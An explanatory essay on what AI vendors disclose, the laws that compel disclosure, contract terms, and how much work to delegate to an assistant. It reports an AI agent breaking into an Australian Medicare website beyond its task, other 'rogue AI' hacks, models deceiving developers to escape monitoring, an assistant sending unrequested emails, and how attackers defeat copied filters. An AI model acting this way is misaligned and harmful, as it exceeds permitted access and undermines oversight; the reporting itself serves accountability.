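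## What vendors would need to disclose, to whom, and what can compel them

Remote attestation can confirm that a server still runs the software an auditor examined, but it can't show a customer how long Calder keeps a supply contract, how often its filters fail, or whether an intruder got into its logs last month. Only Calder and Orrin Labs could know these things, so the customer depends on them to disclose what they know.

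Vendors don't need to disclose everything to everyone. The table below covers ten kinds of information. "Customer" includes a serious buyer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and "public" includes the researchers and journalists who read disclosures on other people's behalf.

| Information | Who needs it | Decision it informs | Harm that disclosure could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and version | Public | Whether earlier tests and audits still apply | Almost none; rivals learn who supplies the model |
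| Data retention and staff access | Public, for the rules; customer, for records of access to its own files | Whether to upload a confidential file | Little, if the vendor leaves out staff names and system details |
| System prompt | Public or customer; auditor, for the full text | Whether the assistant's instructions conflict with the customer's interests | Rivals can copy it; attackers can look for gaps in it |
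| Test results with methods | Public, for results; customer and auditor, for full methods | Which tasks to give the assistant | Test questions may end up in training data; working attacks may spread |
| Kinds of safeguard | Public | Which protections the customer must add | Little |
| Measured failure rates of safeguards | Customer, auditor, regulator | Whether to connect a mailbox, and which actions need a person's approval | Attackers may pick the weakest product; claimants may quote the figures |
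| Incidents | Affected customers and regulator at once; public after the repair | Whether to suspend the assistant | Attackers may use a flaw before the vendor repairs it |
| Changes | Customer, auditor | When to test again | Details of a new filter may point to the gap it closes |
| Training data | Auditor, regulator; public, for a summary | Whether test scores are reliable; whether to bring a copyright claim | Rivals learn costly methods; the vendor may face lawsuits |
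| Architecture | Auditor, regulator | How to test the model's internals | Rivals save research costs |

### Which disclosures matter most

A disclosure matters for trust if it could change what somebody does. If Calder discloses that it keeps flagged files for two years, a company may leave out its most sensitive contracts. The company may disconnect the mailbox if it learns of an incident, and it has reason to repeat its tests when it receives a change notice. Retention, staff access and incidents are the most important disclosures for a customer to request because outside testing would not reveal them.

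Calder would also need to disclose how often its safeguards fail. A customer can measure this itself, but it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. Calder can run that many trials once for all its customers. The failure rate is only useful if customers also know the number of trials, who designed the attacks, and which version and settings Calder tested. "2% of attacks succeeded" could describe 50 attacks that Calder's staff wrote in an afternoon or 50,000 from a program that kept adapting to the assistant's defences.

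Vendors can easily disclose the model's name and version, and without them nobody can tell whether any other result still applies. The system prompt is less important than many people assume, because it may be only part of the instructions the model receives. A customer reading it might find an instruction to recommend Calder's own products, but an auditor who can see all the instructions is better placed to look for conflicts of interest.

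Architecture, meaning the arrangement of a model's layers and the connections between them, matters much less to an ordinary customer. If Orrin Labs announced that Orrin 5 has 80 layers and 400 billion parameters, the customer still wouldn't know whether it omits clause 14. Two models with the same architecture can behave very differently, because training determines the values of the parameters. Further training can even remove a model's refusals without changing its architecture. Architectural details are useful to an auditor planning tests of the model's internals, or to a company that wants to run the model on its own servers. OpenAI and Google scored zero for disclosing basic facts such as size and architecture, but a missing retention policy would be a bigger problem for someone with a confidential contract.

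The customer does need to know the architecture of the whole product, meaning which companies' servers receive the contract, where the filters sit, and what the email tool can reach. Calder could show this in a one-page diagram without revealing anything about how Orrin Labs built its model.

### Whether attackers would learn the defences

Vendors object that publishing a defence weakens it. Cryptographers answer with a well-known principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. This works because only the key has to be secret. A modern 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so knowing the design doesn't help a thief guess it, and the owner can quickly replace a key that leaks.

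A filter has no key. It gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold, so an attacker with a copy can try variations in private until one scores low enough. If each variation independently has probability *q* of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of *k* variations does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose *q* is one in 1,000. If Calder suspends an account after 100 attempts, an attacker who has to use the live product has about a 10% chance of success. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test 10,000 variations on their own computer, will almost certainly find one that works, and can then send Calder only that one. A vendor therefore has good reason to withhold a filter's parameters, thresholds and training examples, as well as any working attack it hasn't yet fixed.

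Kerckhoffs's principle does apply to permission rules. If Calder's software can send email only to addresses that an administrator has approved, an attacker who learns of the rule gains very little, because clever wording won't add an address to the list. A vendor that says it must keep such a rule secret has probably built it badly.

Knowing that a filter exists and what it screens for is also much less useful to an attacker than having a copy of the filter. Attackers already expect filters, and can discover which subjects are forbidden by triggering them. Published failure rates might draw attackers to the weakest product, but customers could use the same figures to avoid it. A more practical problem is that a vendor that publishes a 2% failure rate may lose business to a competitor that has worse filters and publishes nothing, so customers or regulators have good reason to demand the same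 measurements from every vendor.

### Trade secrets and unreadable documents

Trade secrecy is a strong objection to publishing training data and methods, because rivals could copy them instead of paying for their own experiments. But it is a weak reason to withhold most of what customers need to know. For example, a rival could do nothing useful with the fact that Calder keeps flagged files for two years.

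Vendors can choose who sees the secrets that remain. Showing a secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement normally doesn't end its legal protection, although it adds another person who could leak it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, has a sensible rule for published documents. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A customer could ask Calder to follow the same rule for its test reports.

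These documents can help people who don't read them, if someone competent does and can protest. Another objection is that nobody reads or understands them, and it has some force, since the paragraph about Claude Fable 5's covert limit was easy to miss. But researchers found it, and their protests helped users who had never opened the system card.

Vendors could make their disclosures easier to read by using the same measures. Partnership on AI notes that developers report their models' environmental effects in different ways, and calls standards crucial. Safety figures are also hard to compare if one vendor counts attacks and another counts conversations. The objection is strongest when the model is inscrutable, and in that case measured failure rates are more useful to most people than a fuller description of the model.

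### Public evidence and private briefings

Partnership on AI argues that private disclosures alone, even full disclosures to regulators and auditors, can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible.

Private disclosure can support trust if outsiders can see what the recipient concluded and did about it. Airline passengers trust aircraft without reading what manufacturers file confidentially with regulators, but they can read public accident reports, and they hear about it when a regulator grounds an aircraft. A customer who hears only that Orrin Labs "briefed the government" has no more evidence than before.

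*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more detailed case for disclosure, focusing on the risk of humanity losing control of AI. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. She argues that the problem with audits is that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She thinks companies and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that investigators aren't lying, but could form their own view of what the evidence means.

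Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is hard to do in private because sharing details with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development than employees do, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

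Cotra and the vendors agree that competitors read what a company publishes. Vendors object that rivals can copy their methods, while Cotra sees a benefit because rivals can copy their safeguards. Each is right about a different kind of information, so a company could publish how it monitors its agents and withhold what makes them capable. The choice is harder for methods that serve both purposes. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some intellectual property, and acknowledges that METR published neither its prompts nor its code.

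The argument applies only partly to an office assistant, because customers don't need to settle questions about humanity's future before using one. The point about judging evaluators applies best. If Calder's experts publish their methods and results, any customer's security adviser can judge whether they did serious work.

### Audit trails for customers

Some information concerns only one customer and should never be public, such as a record of where its contract went. In *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?* (2023), Huynh, Seymour and colleagues showed early on that an assistant could keep such a record. They modified Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant, to log each step of a request.

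The logging system used templates written in advance for events such as an app sending a user's data to an outside service. The templates had blanks for details like the app's name and the data it sent. Added code filled in the blanks as the assistant worked, and the software could later link the records into a chain from the user's request to the result. A user could ask which services got their personal data and learn that the assistant had sent their location to a particular service. Because the answer came from a search of the logs, it was much better evidence than a language model's own account of what it did.

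The researchers concluded that commercial assistants lacked this feature because of a business decision, not a technical limit, which was fair for basic logging. They proposed that companies like Amazon and Google begin by recording every time an app requests personal data through the official permission system. Following the data further is harder because when an app runs on another company's servers, the assistant's maker can't see what happens there. The same would be true of a contract that Calder passes to Orrin Labs. The logs also contain personal data, so they need protection too.

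Mycroft was simpler than today's assistants, but the idea suits them well because they act through software tools that are easy to log. Calder could give each customer a list of the files its assistant opened, the addresses it wrote to and the companies that received the text. This would reveal nothing about Orrin 5 that a competitor could use.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

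The developer must also inform downstream firms, the companies that build products on its model. If Orrin 5 is on the European market, Orrin Labs has to give Calder enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The Act's minimum contents include the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data. They don't include test results, so Calder could receive a compliant document and still not know how often Orrin 5 obeys a planted instruction.

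The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard documentation form. The form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms. For example, the AI Office can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, while downstream firms get a range. Developers who sign the code's transparency chapter agree to give downstream firms the information marked for them and to answer reasonable requests for more, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

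Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

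Calder's customers have no matching right to the documents. Calder has to share them only if its customers' contracts require it, and Orrin Labs may have made the information confidential. Customers can still ask Calder whether it has received the documents and what limitations they describe.

### What American law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses and restrictions, summaries of their risk assessments, and how much outside evaluators were involved.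 They can do this in a system card.

None of these duties covers data retention, staff access or the system prompt. Lawmakers designed the required documents to address catastrophic risks, which are a different problem from the leaked contract a company might worry about. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also doesn't apply to Calder, because Calder only licenses its model.

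Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They don't have to inform customers, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries that don't identify the companies. The public might have learned more under earlier versions of the bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments made developers' assessments of their internally used models confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

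The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of model parameters or a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the incident counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. State officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

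An investigation can compel much more disclosure than the reporting rule does. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI in September and subpoenaed details of its model security. The state sued on 16 November. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". A lawsuit may make internal documents public, but it comes after the damage, and a court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

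New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53, but its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. Under *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't postpone the report until it has finished investigating. These reports are exempt from public disclosure. The law firm Davis Polk notes that penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, that the act lacks California's protections for whistleblowers, and that it gives private parties no right to sue. A customer harmed by a violation would have to rely on the state or on some other legal claim.

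Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says California's approach trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It argues that California still needs stronger evaluators and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports the point about incident information.

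California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates a class of state-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but a court can take an approved audit into account if someone later sues the developer, which gives developers some reason to volunteer for one.

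Federal disclosure is mostly voluntary, and part of it is secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to the most advanced models. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but said it had a duty to disclose the standards and how the process works. Without that information, a customer who hears that a model went through federal review doesn't know what the reviewers looked for or whether a model can fail. The later White House accord on outside auditors is public but also voluntary.

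Congress may change this. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, has sections on transparency and on audits by licensed outside organisations. Any loss of control of a model, or any failure of the model's risk-mitigation measures, would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much more likely to qualify. But the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and nobody has formally introduced it.

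### Rules for health and banking

Customers in some regulated industries can get more from a vendor because the law dictates part of the contract. In American health care, the privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a written agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient information for it. The agreement must limit what the company does with the information, and require it to report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. It must also require the company to return or destroy the information when the agreement ends, if feasible. If Calder wanted to summarise patient records, it would need such an agreement with the hospital and another with Orrin Labs. It would have to report a breach without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering it.

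European banks have stronger audit rights under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and covers financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. When a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator the right to inspect the supplier. The supplier must also warn the bank of developments that could seriously affect the service. But a bank might reasonably decide that summarising supply contracts is not a critical function, in which case a shorter list of terms applies.

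These two rules determine who may see the data and who must report a problem, but neither sets a standard for how an AI model should behave. A hospital could have a fully compliant HIPAA agreement with a vendor whose assistant invents diagnoses.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

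OpenAI discovered the breach during a later review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the security team recorded it.

The table compares these dates with the notice periods in three American laws, counted from 12 August. None of these laws would have covered this breach, but their deadlines are useful models for a contract.

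| Event or deadline | Date in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The agent breaks into the site | 19 June |
| OpenAI has an internal record of the breach | 12 August at the latest |
| 72 hours later, as in New York's RAISE Act | 15 August |
| 15 days later, as in California's SB 53 | 27 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September |
| 60 days later, HIPAA's outer limit | 11 October |

A 72-hour deadline would have brought the news almost four weeks earlier, but a 60-day deadline might have made no difference. Only better monitoring could have shortened the roughly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach, because any deadline that starts at discovery would have begun too late.

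OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach's impact relatively minor, since the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He still called the late notice utterly unacceptable. When the Prime Minister of Australia announced the breach at a *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September, investigators had started three months late and were still trying to establish whether it had affected other government systems. During such a delay, a victim may delete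 logs it needs, and an attacker could use the same flaw.

Some delay is understandable, because checking billions of runs takes time and a company that reports every suspicion at once will send many false alarms. But OpenAI could have sent the agency a short, provisional notice in August with the name of the site the agent had entered and how it got in, and sent the rest later.

A contract might not have helped Services Australia, because it was the agent's victim, not its user. Customers can negotiate a right to be notified, but people outside the contract depend on the law or the company's goodwill.

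### Contract terms to ask for

For most customers, a contract is the best way to compel disclosure because they can enforce it themselves. The table compares weak terms with better ones for the fictional Calder Assistant. The exact periods are suggestions, and a customer with less sensitive files could accept longer ones.

| Subject | Weak term | Better term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes | "We may update the service at any time" | 30 days' notice before Calder changes the model, the assistant's tools, its subcontractors or its retention rules; notice of urgent security fixes within two working days afterwards |
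| Incidents | "We will notify you where the law requires it" | Notice to a named contact within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that any person or AI agent has accessed the customer's data without permission, at Calder or Orrin Labs |
| Retention | "We keep data for as long as necessary" | Deletion within 30 days, including backups and copies at Orrin Labs; a fixed limit for flagged files; written confirmation on request |
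| Audit rights | "Reports are available on request" | Full assurance reports every year; a log of each time someone opens the customer's files; an independent examination after a serious incident |
| Test data | "We test our products rigorously" | For each major release, the tests, the number of trials and failures, the version and settings, and who ran them; permission for the customer to run its own tests, including simulated attacks |

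The exception for urgent fixes is important because the notice period would protect attackers if Calder had to wait 30 days before blocking a new attack. Customers should also expect some delay if the police ask Calder to keep an investigation quiet.

Notice is of little use to a customer that can't act on it. The contract should let the customer stay on the old version for a while, if Calder can offer that, or leave with a refund if a change makes the assistant unsuitable. The customer must also provide a contact address that somebody reads every day, including weekends.

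Calder can't honestly promise a buyer more than Orrin Labs has promised Calder. If Orrin Labs keeps prompts for 90 days, Calder can't honor a 30-day deletion clause. The buyer should therefore ask to see the matching terms in Calder's contract with Orrin Labs, or at least a written summary of them.

A large bank can probably get most of this, especially if it can point to a law that requires the clause. A company with 20 accounts may have to take Calder's standard terms. It can still ask for incident notice to a named contact and a fixed retention limit, which are easy for Calder to provide, and leave individual audit rights to bigger customers. If a vendor refuses even those two requests, the company can take that into account before uploading any contracts.

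## Deciding how much to delegate when questions remain

If a small company has to accept Calder's standard terms and decides to use the assistant, it will start with some of its questions unanswered. It can still choose how much to delegate for each task. With email, for example, the assistant could write drafts that an employee edits and sends, send emails that an employee has approved, or send emails by itself. The more the company delegates, the stronger the evidence it needs that the assistant can be trusted.

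### A procedure in six steps

1. List everything the assistant could see and do with its current accounts and permissions, including things nobody intends it to do. An assistant that needs one email thread may be able to read the whole mailbox.
2. For each task, write down the worst plausible harm, roughly what it would cost, and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Set the evidence that each level of delegation would require.
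4. Compare those requirements with the evidence in hand, such as the claims table, test results and audit reports. Treat "not stated" as no evidence.
5. Grant the highest level that the evidence supports. If it doesn't support even drafting, keep the files away from the assistant.
6. Name the events that will reopen the decision, and set a review date in case none of them happens.

The company should set its requirements before it looks at the evidence, or it will be tempted to choose a standard that the evidence happens to meet. The table gives a possible starting point.

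| Level | If the harm is small and someone can undo it | If the harm is serious or permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | Acceptable published rules on retention and staff access | The same rules in the contract, and an audit that covers the assistant |
| Acting after review | A few dozen clean trials on real tasks | Several hundred clean trials, and a measured rate at which reviewers catch errors |
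| Acting alone | Enough clean trials to show that review would cost more than it saves | The same, plus tests with hostile inputs, notice of changes, and fixed limits on what the assistant can do |

Even if a person approves every draft, the assistant has to read the supply contract before it can write one, and careful editing won't help if the vendor leaks the contract. The company therefore has to settle its questions about confidentiality before it grants any level of delegation. Brookings' *Should consumers and businesses use AI assistants?* (2025) advises businesses not to expose irreplaceable information to assistants and suggests insurance against the loss of confidential material. For some harms, such as a patient's death, no affordable number of trials would justify letting the assistant act alone.

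The company should reconsider its decision after events such as a new version or tool, different retention rules, an incident at Calder or Orrin Labs, or a worse result when it reruns its tests. It should also reconsider after internal changes, such as staff using the assistant for a new kind of document or reviewers getting twice as much to read. The person who approves the assistant should add the requirements and the level of delegation granted to the dated claims table.

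### A clinic that sends 50,000 letters a year

Suppose a hypothetical clinic sends its patients 50,000 letters a year, and an assistant that writes them would save $500,000 of staff time. A harmful letter, such as one that gives the wrong dose, would cost the clinic $2,000 on average. The clinic has tested the assistant on 600 letters and found no harmful ones, so by the 3/*n* rule the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 250 letters a year.

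If the clinic sends every letter unreviewed, 250 harmful letters would cost $500,000 and cancel the whole saving. Review would cost $100,000 a year and catch 80% of the harmful letters. The other 50 would cost $100,000, leaving a worst-case net gain of $300,000. The table compares this with the position after 6,000 clean trials.

| | 600 clean trials | 6,000 clean trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest failure rate that the test leaves open | 0.5% | 0.05% |
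| Harmful letters a year at that rate, before review | 250 | 25 |
| Worst-case net gain without review | $0 | $450,000 |
| Worst-case net gain with review | $300,000 | $390,000 |

After 600 trials the clinic should review every letter, but after 6,000 it does better without review. Its worst-case gain rises from $300,000 to $450,000 a year, so by this measure the extra trials are worth up to $150,000 a year. Of that, $90,000 comes from reducing the upper limit on losses that may never have been happening, and the remaining $60,000 comes from dropping review.

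The 5,400 extra trials would also cost $27,000, at five minutes a letter and $60 an hour. Even an assistant that writes only one harmful letter in 10,000, which is five times better than the clinic needs to show, has just a 55% chance of completing 6,000 trials without a failure.

The clinic doesn't need 6,000 trials to change its choice. If review costs *v* per letter and catches a share *r* of harmful letters, each of which costs *h*, it pays for itself when the failure rate is above

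*p* = *v*/(*rh*)

Here *v* is $2, *r* is 0.8 and *h* is $2,000, so the break-even rate is 0.125%. About 2,400 trials without a failure would show that the failure rate is below that rate.

The clinic may gain more by separating its letters into types than by running more trials. If a harmful appointment letter costs $100, the break-even rate is 2.5%, and the clinic can stop reviewing appointment letters after 120 clean trials of them. If a harmful letter about medication costs $5,000, the break-even rate is 0.05%, and the clinic needs 6,000 clean trials of medication letters alone. It could soon send appointment letters unreviewed while still reviewing the others.

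A clinic that isn't sure what a harmful letter costs can work out how high that cost would have to be to cancel the assistant's savings. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, calculates this "break-even defect cost" by dividing the saving per task by the extra errors per task that reach the recipient. The assistant saves $10 a letter, so at a failure rate of 0.5% it is worth using without review only if a harmful letter costs less than $2,000. At 0.05%, the limit is $20,000. The clinic then has to judge only whether a harmful letter costs more or less than the limit. Lijo counts extra errors because people make mistakes too. If 0.1% of the letters that staff write themselves are harmful, the assistant's extra error rate is 0.4 percentage points in the first case, and the break-even cost rises to $2,500.

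### Why the ceiling is not a forecast

The 250 letters are only an upper limit, and the test gives no reason to expect that many. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.01%, or five harmful letters a year. Sending all the letters unreviewed would then have gained $490,000 from the start, and the cautious clinic loses $92,000 a year by reviewing them because it doesn't know the true rate.

The true failure rate could also be above the ceiling. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.6% would still pass all 600 trials about 3% of the time, so "worst case" here means the worst case that the test doesn't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level. A clinic that could not survive a loss of $600,000 should use a stricter confidence level or buy insurance.

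This calculation holds only for the version tested, so if the vendor replaces the model in March, the clinic should go back to reviewing every letter until it has tested the replacement. With five such changes a year, the extra trials would cost $135,000, nearly as much as they are worth. Letters that staff already review can serve as trials, and 6,000 letters is only about six weeks' worth. But if reviewers notice only half of the harmful letters, finding none in 6,000 supports a ceiling of 0.1% on the rate of harmful letters, twice as high as the table assumes.

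A fault that affects many letters at once can cost more than the clinic saves. Suppose an update makes the assistant omit a warning from every letter about one drug, and these make up 2% of all letters. Over a year, that would produce 1,000 harmful letters and a loss of $2 million, four times the annual saving. Trials run before the update could not have revealed the fault. Catching it within a month would limit the loss to about $167,000. A clinic that sends letters unreviewed should therefore read a small random sample every day and try each update on a few hundred letters before using it for all of them.

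### How often reviewers miss errors

The clinic's choice after 600 trials depends on review catching 80% of harmful letters, and the evidence on whether people can do this is mixed. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 88%. But speech recognition often produces wrong words that look odd, and the paper warns that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing.

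The figure for omissions is much worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that clinicians with the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions in AI-written notes. If the clinic's reviewers do no better, they miss 125 harmful letters at the 0.5% ceiling, and the worst-case gain falls from $300,000 to $150,000.

Review may also take longer than the clinic assumes. The clinic's $100,000 pays for two minutes per letter at $60 an hour, but clinicians in one simulation that *For the record* cites needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. A letter may be shorter than a note, but at 4.5 minutes each, the review would cost $225,000. If half of the harmful letters also got through, the worst-case gain would be only $25,000.

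Clinicians who review AI-written notes have many errors to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied. Vendors reassure customers that a clinician signs every note. That safeguard depends on the clinician catching these failures, and the audit doesn't measure how many a clinician would have corrected before signing.

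People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have found the right answer alone, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and reading a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing a letter with a patient's record, so these figures don't transfer directly to the clinic, but they give reason to doubt that a senior reviewer solves the problem.

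Automation bias also gets stronger as answers become harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It adds that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The clinic would probably do better to make checking easier, for instance by showing the relevant line of the patient's record beside each dose in the letter.

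Reviewers are probably more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Almost a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, but a clinic reviewer who reads 100 letters a day would see a harmful one about every two days at a failure rate of 0.5%. At 0.05%, the reviewer would see one about every four working weeks, and most people would read faster after a month without one.

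Lijo models this as a reviewer who believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is. If the average time to find an error is *κ* minutes, the mistaken belief costs

*κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes per task, once the model includes the time that others spend dealing with missed errors. The formula applies when the error rate is high enough for even the overconfident reviewer to check something. With *κ* at five minutes, a reviewer who trusts the AI ten times too much appears to save about 12 minutes a task but loses 33.5 overall. One who trusts it ten times too little loses only about 7, so a clinic that has to guess should guess on the cautious side.

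Lijo also tested the idea, but on an AI reviewer. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react less strongly, but a manager who repeats a vendor's accuracy claim to reviewers could easily weaken the review.

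The clinic can measure its own catch rate instead of assuming 80%. It can put known errors into some drafts without telling the reviewers which ones, count how many they find, and make sure none of those drafts goes out. This also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert. Reviewers need a separate method for catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI models that check clinical notes, found that the models did best when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, among versions with a tolerable rate of false alarms, the one that caught the most found only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. It is too weak to replace a reviewer, but a reviewer could use the same method by listing what a letter must contain before reading the draft.

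Another option is to hold only risky actions for approval. Olieslagers and colleagues tried this with Fo, their own company's assistant. Fo avoided violations in 94% of the trap tests, compared with 59% to 75% for three models with basic instructions. The researchers found that Fo tried to send much the same unrequested emails with its guardrails on or off, but the guardrails held each message until the user answered. This protects the user even when the model's judgement is poor. The guardrails failed where their rules had a gap, for example when Fo accepted a meeting on the user's behalf. Fo also interrupted people more. In tests where the user had no objection, it asked 0.42 questions per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the basic models. Someone who nearly always answers yes may stop reading the questions.

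The clinic should check the $500,000 saving as carefully as the catch rate. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The AI's drafts often missed clinical context, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that they could add to doctors' work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 earlier studies of such drafts. In pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit them, and the time savings were inconsistent. If the clinic's assistant saves only $250,000, its worst-case gain after 600 trials and with 80% effective review falls to $50,000. During its trial, the clinic should time the whole job, including editing.

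### Running an open-weight model in-house

The clinic could avoid some of its unanswered questions by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes such open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with their training data and code.

If the clinic runs the model in-house, it knows which version it is using. The model file doesn't change until the clinic replaces it, so 6,000 clean trials remain good evidence as long as the instructions and surrounding software also stay the same and the letters don't change much. The clinic also knows where the letters go if it owns the hardware. If it rents a server or pays another company to host the model, it again has to rely on another company's promises. The clinic writes the system prompt itself and can give an auditor white-box access without a vendor's permission.

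An open release doesn't show the clinic what the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The model's inner workings are also no easier to understand.

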